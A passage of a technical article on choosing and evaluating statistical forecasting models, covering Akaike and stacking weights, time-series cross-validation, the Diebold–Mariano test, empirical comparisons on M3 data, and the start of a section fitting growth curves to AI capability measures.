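Here *p*₁ is the probability that the first model gave to the observation when it was left out, and *w*₁ is that model's weight. Stacking gives A a weight of 0.53 and B 0.47, so the combined forecast is always close to 50%. The stacked forecast has a total log score of −69.2, while the pseudo-BMA combination scores −88.5, hardly better than A alone. The comparison slightly favors stacking because its weights were chosen on the same 100 days.

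A stacking weight reflects what a model adds to the combined forecast, and is not the probability of anything. A good model can get a weight of zero if another model already supplies everything it would add. Doing well where the others fail can earn a poor model a large weight. Near-copies of a model share a weight and leave the combined forecast unchanged. CRAN's *Efficient Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation and WAIC for Bayesian Models* (2026) describes the loo package, which includes stacking and other weighting methods.

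### Five percentages for one result

We can compare the probabilities directly when a larger model has one extra parameter and the sample is large. The larger model then predicts better on average if the parameter's true effect is more than one standard error from zero. Calculating the probability of that requires a prior for the size of the effect, and the table uses two. One treats every size as equally likely, and the other is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of one standard error. The last column uses BIC with 1,000 observations and equal priors on the two models.

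| Larger model's lead in AIC | Akaike weight | Wins in bootstrap samples | Predicts better, any effect size | Predicts better, small effects | Extra parameter is not zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 27% | 16% | 32% | 16% | 3% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 67% | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 73% | 72% | 84% | 50% | 19% |
| 7 | 97% | 94% | 98% | 76% | 74% |

The Akaike weight always lies between the two probabilities of predicting better. So for nested models, if no parameter is exactly zero, as Burnham and Anderson believe, the weight is a reasonable rough guide to which model predicts better. But it is a very poor guide to whether the parameter is zero. An AIC lead of 2 gives the larger model a weight of 73%, while an analyst who initially gave zero a 50% chance would put the chance of a real effect at 19%.

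### What defenders reply

One reply is to stop calling the relative likelihood a probability. *AIC model selection and multimodel inference in behavioral ecology* (Burnham, Anderson and Huyvaert, 2010) describes the methods as providing formal measures of the strength of evidence. An evidence ratio of 2.7 then restates an AIC difference of 2 on another scale. This avoids the trouble with priors and near-copies, but it does not help with the rain models, where an evidence ratio of 256 seems strong but is mostly due to luck.

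Burnham and Anderson also reply that the weights improve predictions. They used measurements of 252 men to build 13 simulated populations, with between one and 13 real effects, and drew 10,000 samples from each. For every sample, they fitted all 8,192 regressions that 13 predictors allow. Averaging the predictions with weights based on AICc always gave a smaller squared error than using the single best model, by 13% to 27%.

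That is good evidence for averaging, but not for reading the weights as probabilities. Averaging with BIC weights also beat the single best model every time, by 3% to 25%, although BIC penalises extra parameters much more heavily. Which weights did better depended on how many effects were real. With one real effect, the AICc average had nearly twice the squared error of the BIC average, and with ten or more it had about 18% less.

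## Forecasting: time order, horizon and change

When cross-validation holds out a random month from a series, it usually leaves the months before and after it in the fitting data. A forecaster never has data from the month after the one being predicted. Random folds can therefore make a model look much better at forecasting than it is, although they do little harm with one common class of models.

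### Random folds in a time series

A random walk is a series that changes each month by an independent random step, here with variance 1. The best forecast of any future month is the current value, with an expected squared error of 1 for next month and 12 for twelve months ahead. But if we hold out a month in the middle of the series, we can predict it with the average of its two neighbours, and the expected squared error is only 0.5. A method that fills gaps from neighbouring months would therefore look twice as accurate as the best one-month forecast and 24 times as accurate as the best one-year forecast.

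*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes this as replacing forecasting with filling in missing values. Some models can't do the second task at all. Many forecasting methods work through a series one value at a time, as the review *Forecasting* (2020) points out, and have trouble when some values are missing.

Autoregressions are an exception. We can arrange the data for an autoregression as a table with one row per month, where the outcome is that month's value and the predictors are, say, the previous two months' values. If cross-validation removes the March row, March's value is still a predictor in the April row, but the model predicts March using only the values for January and February. The other rows help to estimate the coefficients, and if March's error is unrelated to the errors in other months, they contain little else that would help predict March.

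Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, use this to justify ordinary *k*-fold cross-validation under three conditions:

- The only predictors are past values of the series. The model can still be nonlinear, such as a neural network.
- The series is stationary, which means that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time.
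- The model uses enough past values to leave its errors uncorrelated.

A model with too many past values meets the last condition, so *k*-fold cross-validation can be used to trim an autoregression that starts out too large, as *lassopack* (2019) notes. In simulations, Bergmeir and colleagues found that *k*-fold cross-validation compared favourably with testing only on the end of the series, and with a version that also removes the rows near the held-out ones. Its advantage is that it tests on every observation while fitting to most of the data.

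If the model has too few past values, its errors are correlated over time and the cross-validation error can be too low. Caceres and Hyndman's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model* documents an R function that checks for this correlation with a Ljung–Box test. They advise against using the cross-validation result if the test is significant. In a short series, though, the test can easily miss a correlation that matters.

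In a small sample, the bias Lusompa describes can remain even when the errors are uncorrelated. An unexpected rise in March changes the predictors in the April row, which affects the coefficients used to predict March. Only the last observation avoids this problem, because no later row uses it as a predictor. The bias can differ between models and so change their ranking, but it disappears as the sample grows. Lusompa does not estimate its size, but simulations by Bergmeir and colleagues suggest it is often small enough to ignore.

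### Blocks, gaps and drift

When the errors are correlated, we can hold out blocks of consecutive months and leave a gap on each side. The gap should be long enough that months on opposite sides of it are nearly independent. If we split 120 months into ten blocks of 12 and use five-month gaps, most blocks leave 98 months for fitting. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes using gaps with leave-one-out cross-validation, and recommends this for regressions that are only approximations, since these tend to have correlated errors.

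Even with blocks and gaps, the model can learn from data from after the test period. This does no harm if the process is stable, but it gives too favourable a result if the process drifts, because a real forecast has to rely on relationships learned from past data.

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, tested how drift affects estimates of a model's error. The study simulated 1,000 autoregressive series, typically of 10,000 values each. Schnaubelt used eight schemes to estimate the model's error from the first 80% of each series, and compared the estimates with its actual error on the last 20%. Cross-validation gave the most accurate estimates when the process was stable, but often the least accurate when the coefficients drifted by only about 10%. Schemes that always test on later data did better under that drift.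 The accuracy of cross-validation's estimates also fell fastest as the drift became stronger.

Schnaubelt found the same pattern in a model that used daily prices from 1990 to 2015 to pick stocks from the S&P 500 index. Random folds did worst, and the two kinds of scheme differed by about 10% of the estimated error, which could easily be larger than the difference between two good models.

### Expanding-window evaluation, step by step

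Expanding-window evaluation imitates what a forecaster would have done at each past date. For forecasts *h* months ahead, with *n* months of data:

1. Choose a first training date *m*.
2. Fit the model to months 1 to *m*, including any step that selects predictors or transforms the data.
3. Forecast month *m* + *h* and score the forecast.
4. Add one month to the fitting data and repeat, until the forecast month is *n*.
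5. Average the scores.

This gives *n* − *h* − *m* + 1 scores. With 120 months of data and a first training set that ends at month 60, there are 60 one-month-ahead forecasts or 49 twelve-month-ahead forecasts.

An earlier first training date provides more scores but favours small models, because the early scores come from models fitted to much less data than the final model will have. Compared with using all 120 months, the squared error from estimating each coefficient is on average 39% higher if we start at month 60 and twice as high if we start at month 24.

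The window can also have a fixed length and drop the oldest month each time it adds a new one. Suppose monthly readings have a noise variance of 1 around a level that moves each month by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1. If we forecast with the average of the last 17 readings, the squared error is about 0.12 above the minimum. With the average of all 120 readings, it is 0.41 above. If the level never moved, however, the short window's error would be 0.06 above the minimum and the long one's 0.01. We can treat the window's length as part of the model and compare the scores of several lengths, but the final forecast should use the length we choose.

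Refitting at every date is the most realistic approach, but it is slow for large models. A common compromise is to refit once a year, or to move the date forward in blocks as Schnaubelt did. The test should also use the data as they stood at each forecast date. Statistical agencies revise figures such as economic growth for years after first publishing them, so a test on the revised figures uses information that no forecaster had at the time.

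A simple average of forecast scores gives every date equal weight, so large errors during one crisis can determine which model scores best. Plotting the scores by date helps show when this happens. Reporting each horizon separately also helps, because an average over horizons from one to twelve months mostly reflects the longest ones, where the errors are largest.

### Overlapping forecasts and the Diebold–Mariano test

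The 49 twelve-month forecasts contain much less information than 49 independent ones would. The forecasts made in January and February have eleven months in common, so anything unexpected in those months affects both errors. For a random walk with normal steps, the errors of forecasts made *j* months apart have a correlation of 1 − *j*/12, and their squared errors have a correlation of (1 − *j*/12)². The average of the 49 squared errors is therefore about as reliable as an average of six or seven independent ones.

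The Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, allows for this overlap when it compares two sets of forecasts. Let *d*ₜ be the difference between the two forecasts' scores at date *t*, let *N* be the number of dates, and let γⱼ be the covariance between differences *j* dates apart. Then

test statistic = average of *d*ₜ / √(*V*/*N*)

*V* = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ₍ₕ₋₁₎)

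The statistic is the paired comparison used for cross-validation scores, with covariances added. If the score differences were correlated like the squared errors above, a lead of 2.8 ordinary standard errors would shrink to 1.0. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) attribute the test's immediate success to its simplicity and the wide range of scores it works with.

The Diebold-Mariano test works badly with little data, which is often when forecasters need it. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that the estimate of the variance *V* is frequently negative for forecasts several steps ahead, and the statistic then can't be computed. As with Vuong's test, the normal approximation can also fail for nested models. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024)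 deals with this by adding a small random disturbance to both the numerator and the denominator of the statistic.

### One step ahead or twelve

The log-likelihood of a time series is the sum of the log scores of one-step forecasts, each based on the values before it. AIC corrects this sum because the parameters were fitted to the same series. It therefore estimates how well the model would forecast one step ahead if the same process continued. According to *Facts and fallacies of the AIC*, minimizing AIC is equivalent in large samples to minimizing the squared error of one-step forecasts.

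The model that forecasts best one step ahead may not forecast best at longer horizons. Suppose each month's value is 0.9 times the previous month's plus an independent shock with variance 1, so the series keeps returning to an average of zero. The table gives the expected squared error of the correct model and of two simpler forecasts, ignoring the error from estimating parameters.

| Forecast | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
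| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct model | 1.00 | 3.78 | 4.84 |
| No change from the latest value | 1.05 | 4.93 | 7.55 |
| Long-run average | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

If the correct model isn't among the candidates, "no change" will have an AIC well over 100 lower than the long-run average with 120 months of data. "No change" is the right choice for forecasting next month, but the long-run average is better from seven months ahead onwards.

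The penalty can also be wrong. Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, considers regressions that predict a value directly from data *h* months older. Their errors overlap, so the coefficients are noisier than AIC assumes. In an example where each predictor has a correlation of ρʲ with its own value *j* months earlier, and the errors are equally weighted sums of *h* shocks, the right cost per coefficient on AIC's scale is

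2 × [1 + 2 × sum of ρʲ(1 − *j*/*h*) for *j* from 1 to *h* − 1]

The appropriate penalty per parameter is AIC's usual 2 for one-month forecasts. For twelve-month forecasts it is 5.3 if ρ is 0.5 and 16.5 if ρ is 0.9, and it approaches 24 as ρ approaches 1. AIC's penalty is therefore too small for twelve-month forecasts, and it selects models that are too large. Leave-one-out cross-validation does the same, because the months next to the held-out one share most of its shocks.

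Hansen recommends leaving out every month less than *h* months away from the one being predicted, which for *h* = 12 means 23 months at a time. The proof that this is approximately unbiased is only a sketch, but simulations with 50 observations support the claim. They compared a regression on past values, a forecast of zero, and methods that choose or average between the two. Averaging, with weights based on the leave-*h*-out errors, gave the lowest squared error in nearly every case. The advantage over leave-one-out was largest at long horizons in series that changed slowly.

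Expanding-window evaluation needs no special penalty, because we can score the forecasts at whatever horizon we care about. But it needs a longer history, since the number of independent errors falls as the horizon grows.

### Comparisons that AIC cannot make

ARIMA and exponential smoothing are two popular families of forecasting models. ARIMA models predict a series from its past values and past forecast errors, usually after differencing, which replaces the values with the changes between them. Exponential smoothing forecasts with averages that give less weight to older data. Its statistical version is called ETS, for error, trend and seasonality.

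AIC can't compare ARIMA models with different amounts of differencing, because differencing removes observations from the start of the series. Subtracting the value from the same month a year earlier, for example, removes the first twelve observations from monthly data. If the errors are normal with variance 1, each missing observation lowers AIC by about 2.84, so the differenced model gets an advantage of about 34 whether or not its forecasts are better. In other units, the missing observations could raise its AIC instead. *Facts and fallacies of the AIC*, by the statistician Rob Hyndman, explains that the R function auto.arima therefore chooses the amount of differencing with a separate test and uses AIC only for the rest of the model.

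AIC values also aren't comparable between ETS and ARIMA models. The simplest ETS model gives the same forecasts as an ARIMA model with one difference and one past error, but their AIC values differ because ETS estimates a starting level and scores every observation, while the ARIMA model takes the first observation as given and scores only the changes after it.

The textbook section OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS* fits both families to 80 quarters of Australian cement production and forecasts the next 25.

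| | ARIMA | ETS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AICc reported by the software | −107.3 | −0.6 |
| Typical error on the fitted data | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| Typical error on the next 25 quarters | 0.200 | 0.184 |

Measured by root mean squared error, the two models fit almost equally well and ETS forecast slightly better, yet by the usual rules of thumb a difference of 107 would rule out the ETS model. The difference is an artefact of the ETS software, which drops a constant from the likelihood. Restoring it would lower the ETS value by 123.5 and put that model ahead by 17. This comparison would still be invalid, because the ARIMA model uses seasonal differencing and so is scored on four fewer quarters.

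Hyndman adds in *AIC calculations* that some R functions only approximate the ARIMA likelihood, so even two ARIMA models may not be comparable if we fit them with different functions. A few programs avoid these problems. For example, R-bloggers' *Detecting patterns in white noise* (2024) uses an ARIMA function from R's smooth package whose models are all comparable. Without such a function, we can add up each model's one-step log scores over the same dates and in the same units, or use expanding-window evaluation. OTexts uses expanding windows to compare one-step forecasts of Australian air passengers, and reports a mean squared error of 7.9 for ETS and 9.6 for ARIMA.

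### Scoring on all the data or only on later data

Economists have long argued about whether to judge models on the full sample or on forecasts of later data. Researchers often find that a predictor is statistically significant in the full sample but doesn't improve out-of-sample forecasts. Many conclude from this that the relationship was never real.

Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, reject this conclusion. They argue that full-sample tests find predictability more often than out-of-sample tests because they are often better at detecting a real effect. In their view, searching through many predictors, a misspecified model or unmodelled changes in the process cannot plausibly explain the difference. In an earlier version of the paper, they show that both kinds of test are equally reliable when there is no real effect, if the analyst uses the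 right critical values.

Comparing models on out-of-sample forecasts can lose a lot of power. Suppose a predictor's true effect is three standard errors when estimated from all 120 months. An ordinary test at the 5% level would detect it about 85% of the time, and including it would lower AIC by 8 on average. If we instead compare 60 one-month forecasts with and without the predictor, starting from month 60, the model with the predictor will on average be ahead by only about 0.8 paired standard errors. Special critical values for nested models recover only some of the lost power.

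Diebold agreed in 2015, in a retrospective on the Diebold–Mariano test. He wrote that he and Mariano had meant the test for comparing forecasts, such as those of two professional forecasters, and that simpler and more powerful full-sample methods exist for comparing models. Hansen and Timmermann observe in their comment on the retrospective that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgemental forecasts, because so few exist.

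The case for out-of-sample tests is strongest when the process changes, but averaging their scores can hide the change, just as AIC can. Suppose model A's log score is 0.1 higher than B's in each of the first 90 months, and B's is 0.2 higher in each of the last 30. If they have the same number of parameters, AIC favours A by 6, although B is better now. If expanding-window scoring starts at month 31, the two models have the same average score. Looking at the scores by date reveals the change, and we can do that with a full-sample fit as well, or test directly for a break.

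Misspecification is a better reason to use out-of-sample tests. AIC's penalty depends on the model being roughly right and applies only to the one-step-ahead log score. An expanding-window test measures the error the forecaster cares about, at the relevant horizon, without relying on the model's assumptions about its errors.

Out-of-sample tests also protect against searching through many models until one fits, but only if the analyst looks at the test data once, because the best of many test scores is partly luck. Analysts also usually know what happened in the test period. An economist who builds a model today knows about the 2008 financial crisis, and will probably include variables that would have helped to predict it, even if the data used to fit the model stop in 2006.

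For a short, fairly stable series and a one-step forecast, the loss of power seems the bigger problem, which favours AICc. Errors in AIC's assumptions probably matter more when the series is long and has changed before, or when the forecast is many steps ahead.

### Beyond the data

Both methods score models by how well they describe the past, but models that describe it equally well can give very different forecasts. Suppose a quantity follows an S-shaped logistic curve, doubling every year at first and then levelling off towards a ceiling. When it reaches 5% of the ceiling, it is only 5% below an exponential curve with the same early growth. If yearly measurements have errors of about 10%, the whole record up to that point separates the two curves by less than 0.2 units of log score, which is too little for AIC or one-step forecasts to distinguish them. Seven years later, the exponential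 curve is nearly eight times as high as the logistic one.

Testing forecasts seven years ahead would help only if the record contained a period in which growth slowed. Otherwise, evidence for a ceiling has to come from outside the series, for instance from the size of the market or a physical limit.

Neither AIC nor cross-validation can detect a break that hasn't happened yet. An expanding-window test includes the forecast errors caused by past breaks, so it gives some idea of how well each model copes with them and how quickly it recovers. That is useful only if future breaks resemble past ones and the record is long enough to contain some. An event that occurs on average once in 50 years is absent from about two-thirds of 20-year records, and in those records a model's score is no worse if it would fail badly in such an event.

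## What forecasting studies have found

Several studies have used later data to compare forecasting models chosen by AIC with those chosen by held-out error. Their forecast errors are usually within a few percent of each other, and which rule does better varies by data set. Averaging the forecasts of several sensible models reduces error by a similar amount, but more reliably.

Much of this research uses the 3,003 time series from the M3 competition, a forecasting contest whose results appeared in 2000. Most of the series come from business and economics.

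### AIC or a withheld period

Billah, King and colleagues (2005), in *Exponential Smoothing Model Selection for Forecasting*, compared ways of choosing among three kinds of exponential smoothing: a basic version, one with a trend, and one with both a trend and a seasonal pattern. One rule withheld part of each series and chose the method with the lowest error on that part, measured, for example, by average percentage error. Another always used the most general method, on the theory that it reduces to a simpler one when the simpler one fits the data. The third used information criteria. AIC performed best on both simulated series and series from M3. Snyder and Ord (2009), in *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion*, also found AIC slightly better on average than selection using withheld data.

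The margin was small. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) add in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series* that the withheld data supplied few forecasts on which to base a choice. Billah and colleagues suspected that this explained their result.

Comparing exponential smoothing models by AIC requires deciding whether their starting values for level, trend and seasonal pattern count as parameters, a question Snyder and Ord discuss. A monthly model with a trend and a seasonal pattern has 12 more free starting values than a model with only a level. Counting them shifts the comparison by 24 AIC units, more than twice the difference that Burnham and Anderson treat as close to decisive.

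### Choosing by many past forecasts

Repeating the forecasts from successive dates gives more errors on which to base the choice of model. Fildes and Petropoulos did this with 998 monthly M3 series, each cut to 126 months. Their 12 candidates included the no-change forecast, several kinds of exponential smoothing, ARIMA, and Theta, the method that did best in M3. They forecast 1 to 18 months ahead from every month after the 48th, used the earlier errors to choose a method for each series, and scored the choices on months 91 to 126.

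They repeated this for all 4,083 possible pools of two or more methods. The table combines their results for pools of different sizes and shows how often choosing a method separately for each series gave a lower median percentage error than two simpler strategies.

| How they chose a method for each series | Beat one method for all series | Beat an equal-weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best fit to past data, one month ahead | 20% of pools | 35% of pools |
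| Best past forecasts, one month ahead | 61% | 80% |
| Best past forecasts at the same horizon | 54% | 88% |
| Best past forecasts, averaged over 1–18 months | 94% | 96% |

The first rule has no penalty for parameters, so we can learn little about AIC from its failure. Among the other three, averaging over all horizons worked better than matching the horizon exactly, probably because the average uses many more errors and is less noisy.

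These percentages make the advantage look bigger than it is. The pools all draw on the same 12 methods and the same series, so the thousands of comparisons are not independent. The best single method, simple exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data, had a median error of 7.3% when applied to every series. The best strategy that Fildes and Petropoulos found was only about 2% better, and they identified it using the test data, which overstates its advantage. Picking the best method for each series with hindsight would have cut the error to 5.3%, but part of that gain is luck that no rule could have predicted.

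Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing* (2006) called the research on model selection inconclusive. It found that applying a damped trend, one that gradually flattens out, to every series was still hard to beat.

Fildes and Petropoulos also tried their recommendations on 251 monthly series from a British maker of household and personal care products. With 40 months of history and forecasts up to three months ahead, choosing a method for each series beat a damped trend by 5%. But their recommended strategy did worse than the damped trend on the seasonal series, partly because 40 months contain each season only three or four times. Averaging did very well against both kinds of selection, although it had been ineffective on most groups of the longer M3 series. Short histories may therefore favour averaging, but one company's data can't establish that.

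They did not compare a single forecast date with many dates for the same candidates. The difference between their success with many dates and Billah and colleagues' poor result with withheld data could therefore also be because the studies were choosing between different methods.

### AICc, cross-validation and averaging on four data sets

Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos made the most direct comparison in *Another look at forecast selection and combination* (2018). They fitted 30 exponential smoothing models to each of 2,426 series and chose between them either by AICc or by the squared error of forecasts made from successive dates in a 36-period validation stretch. They then forecast up to 18 periods ahead from 19 dates in the final 36 periods.

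The table shows the average change in absolute error compared with using the model with the lowest AICc, so negative numbers are improvements. The Akaike weights are based on AICc, and the cross-validation weights are inversely proportional to each model's squared error.

| Data | Series | Model chosen by cross-validation | Average with Akaike weights | Average with cross-validation weights | Equal-weighted average |
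| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M3, monthly | 1,020 | −0.9% | −1.9% | −4.5% | +3.3% |
| US inventories, monthly | 323 | +1.6% | −0.8% | +2.0% | +7.7% |
| Manufacturer's sales, weekly | 229 | +0.9% | −0.9% | +0.2% | +1.9% |
| Supermarket sales, daily | 854 | +1.9% | −0.9% | +2.1% | +4.1% |
| All | 2,426 | +0.6% | −1.3% | −0.9% | +4.0% |

In any one data set, the difference in accuracy between AICc and cross-validation is about as large as the gain from averaging with Akaike weights. But selecting by cross-validation gives better forecasts than AICc in only one data set and worse forecasts in three, while averaging improves the forecasts in every one. Kourentzes and colleagues credit Kolassa with showing in 2011, also with exponential smoothing, that averaging with Akaike weights gives better forecasts than selecting a single model by information criteria.

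The equal-weighted average did badly because many of the 30 models were unsuitable. If a series has no seasonal pattern, for example, including a dozen seasonal forecasts makes the average less accurate. Akaike weights for unsuitable models are close to zero. Weights based on one over the squared error are much more even, so bad forecasts affect the average more. Kourentzes and colleagues got the best overall result in their study by discarding the worst three-quarters of the models by cross-validation error, then averaging the rest with inverse-squared-error weights. The error was 1.7% lower than with AICc selection, but only slightly lower than with Akaike weights, which needed no validation data.

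Series length explains only part of this. Cross-validation did worst on the supermarket series, which had only 91 days. Setting aside 36 for the final test and 36 for validation left 19 for the first fit. But cross-validation also lost on the weekly series, which left 101 observations for the first fit, and it won on the M3 series, which left between 48 and 72.

The long horizon also limits how much information cross-validation provides. A 36-period validation set gives 19 forecasts at 18 periods ahead, but they overlap so much that, for a random walk, they provide only about as much information as two independent forecasts.

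### Yearly, quarterly and monthly series

*Combining and Pooling Forecasts Based on Selection Criteria*, a conference presentation by Barrow, Kourentzes and Petropoulos, covers all of M3 and reports results by frequency. The table gives average percentage errors for forecasts up to six years, eight quarters or 18 months ahead, and up to eight periods ahead for the other series.

| Series | AIC | BIC | Held-out error | Equal weights | Akaike weights |
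| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly (645) | 18.86 | 17.86 | 17.85 | 16.65 | 17.59 |
| Quarterly (756) | 9.89 | 9.77 | 9.95 | 9.64 | 9.59 |
| Monthly (1,428) | 14.38 | 14.29 | 14.79 | 15.20 | 14.06 |
| Other (174) | 4.28 | 4.37 | 4.56 | 4.38 | 4.29 |

AIC did worst on the yearly series, none of which has more than 41 observations. BIC did as well there as held-out error, which suggests that AIC did badly because its penalty is light in small samples. Averaging also made the most difference on the yearly series, where equal weights cut the error by 7% compared with the best selection rule. On the monthly series, equal weights did worse than every selection rule.

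Akaike weights beat selection by AIC by 7% on yearly series, 3% on quarterly and 2% on monthly, and the two performed almost equally on the remaining series. Together with the four data sets above and Kolassa's earlier result, this result makes the advantage of Akaike weights the best-supported finding in these studies. However, the evidence comes largely from exponential smoothing, and several of the studies use the M3 series, so their results are not fully independent.

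The ranking of AIC and held-out error is much less stable. On monthly M3 data, selecting by held-out error gave forecasts about 3% worse than selecting by AIC in the presentation, but cross-validation did 0.9% better than AICc in the later paper. The later paper used only series with at least 120 observations, which may have helped cross-validation, but it also used a different error measure and AICc instead of AIC. The error measure can matter a lot. On the quarterly series, held-out error was the worst selection rule by average error and the best by median error.

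Different selection rules can also lead to different models with similar accuracy. AIC and BIC selected the same exponential smoothing model for 87% of the yearly series but only 57% of the monthly ones. Their average errors on the monthly series were still less than 1% apart. With ARIMA models, AIC and BIC selected the same model for 39% of the monthly series.

*On the disagreement of forecasting model selection criteria* (2023) also found widespread disagreement between criteria when choosing among exponential smoothing models on data from M4, the successor to M3. It reports that simple measures of past fit can select well, especially when they concentrate on the most recent observations. This seems to conflict with Fildes and Petropoulos's study, where past fit selected poorly. The candidate models may explain the difference, since selecting by past fit with no penalty for complexity is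 safer when the models all belong to one family than when they include a method as flexible as automatic ARIMA. None of these studies tested that explanation, so the finding about recent fit should count as a single result for now.

### When AICc misses a real pattern

Petropoulos and Siemsen, in *Forecast Selection and Representativeness*, work out when AICc leaves out a pattern that really exists. In their simplest case, a series is higher by γ in every second period, with noise of standard deviation σ around that pattern. One model has only a level, while the other also has the seasonal difference. The level-only model forecasts halfway between the high and low periods, so it is off by γ/2 each time and its error variance is σ² + γ²/4. On average, AICc then favours the seasonal model only if

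log(1 + γ²/(4σ²)) > 2(*n* − 1)/((*n* − 2)(*n* − 3))

The left side is the improvement in fit per observation, and the right side is the extra penalty per observation. If γ is 10, AICc selects the model with the pattern when σ is below 13.8 with 20 observations, or below 30.6 with 80.

A trend is easier to find in a long series, because a level-only model's errors grow as the trend continues. For a rise of 2 per period, their formula gives limits of about 32 with 20 observations and 283 with 80.

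The derivation assumes that the parameters of both models are known exactly. But the seasonal term has to be estimated, and the estimate improves the fit slightly more by matching noise. If we allow for this with least-squares estimates, and count the error variance as a parameter, the limits on σ for the seasonal pattern rise to about 17.5 with 20 observations and 42 with 80. Including the pattern improves forecasts only when σ is below about 22 and 45 respectively, because above those levels estimating the pattern adds more error than omitting it. So on average, AICc favours the worse forecasting model only in a fairly narrow band of noise levels, even though it often picks a model that is formally incorrect.

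Petropoulos and Siemsen then simulated 1,000 series at each of 51 noise levels for both lengths, and applied AICc, cross-validation and their own rule to pairs of exponential smoothing models. Their rule, which they based on how people choose between forecasts, measures how representative a model's forecasts are by comparing them with the past values of the series before the outcomes are known. Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018) had found that combining people's choices with statistical ones beat either alone.

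In short, noisy series with a real trend or seasonal pattern, the representativeness rule chose the correct model more often than AICc or cross-validation did. With 80 observations, the three rules were about equally good at finding a trend. When the series had no pattern, AICc did best, and the other two more often included an unnecessary trend and seasonal term. These results are counts of correct choices, not measures of forecast error, and the simulated patterns never changed. Petropoulos and Siemsen expect smaller differences on real data.

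They also assembled 103,830 real series, including 23,826 yearly, 24,959 quarterly and 50,045 monthly ones, with horizons of 6, 8 and 18 periods. They conclude that choosing by representativeness can improve forecasts. The result is promising, but no other study here tests the rule.

### AIC and BIC for autoregressions

Medel and Salgado (2012), in *Does BIC Estimate and Forecast Better than AIC?*, simulated 1,000 autoregressions of order 6 with small coefficients, from 0.09 down to 0.04. They used AIC and BIC separately to choose an order from 1 to 24, then forecast the next value with each chosen model.

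| Observations | Median order, AIC | Median order, BIC | Average absolute error, AIC | Average absolute error, BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 19 | 17 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 5,000 | 12 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The forecasts differed significantly only with 5,000 observations, and Medel and Salgado conclude that BIC is better in long samples. But extra coefficients cannot explain the 9% difference at that sample size, because even 24 unnecessary ones would raise the average absolute error by only about 0.25%. AIC's median order of 12 is also odd, because in theory it should choose exactly 6 in about two-thirds of samples that long. Something else must have affected the calculation, so this result is weak evidence for BIC.

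With 50 observations, AICc would have penalised a model of order 19 by 75, compared with 42 for AIC, if we count an intercept and the error variance as parameters.

### Short series and the no-change forecast

Choosing well among models matters little if none of them beats a simple forecast. In *Complexity is costly*, Ward, Holmes and colleagues (2014) collected 2,379 series on birds, mammals and fish, each with at least 25 consecutive observations. They fitted 49 models to all but the last five values of each series, then forecast those five. They divided each error by the average one-step change in the earlier data so that errors could be compared across species with very different numbers.

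For birds, mammals and the productivity of marine fish, the best models did only about as well as forecasting no change from the latest value, or slightly better. Linear regression on time and neural networks did especially badly. Ward and colleagues say this is because these models do not tie their forecasts to the last observation.

Even estimating a steady trend can make forecasts worse in series this short. Suppose a population follows a random walk on the logarithmic scale and we have 20 yearly values. If there is no true trend, estimating one raises the expected squared error by 5% one year ahead and by 26% five years ahead. Estimating the trend reduces the expected error only if the true yearly trend is greater than about 0.23 times the standard deviation of the yearly changes.

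The exceptions were pink and sockeye salmon, which have regular population cycles. ARIMA models clearly beat the no-change forecast for these species. Some more flexible methods did as well as ARIMA here, but those flexible methods did worse than the no-change forecast for less cyclic species. The salmon series were also short, so the complex models were worthwhile because of a strong repeating pattern rather than a long record.

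## Curves for AI progress: a current case

Measured AI capability has risen quickly since 2019, but people disagree about whether it follows a steady trend, is speeding up or has begun to level off. Analysts have compared growth curves by AICc, by cross-validation and by fit alone, often on the same 15 or so record-setting AI systems.

Most of the data come from two measures. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, explains the calculation. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*).

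### Eight curves tested on later data

The most thorough forecasting test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It covers four measures: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure by least squares. In the table, *t* is the time since the first observation.

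| Curve | Form | Coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | 2 |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning systems, another for the rest | 4 |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that join at a breakpoint | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* log *t*) | 3 |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | 3 |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | 4 |
| Exponential | *a* + *b* exp(*ct*) | 3 |
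| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | 3 |

Reasoning systems are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The horizon is in logarithms, so a straight line means that the horizon itself grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that it grows faster than that. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at the date *t*₀.

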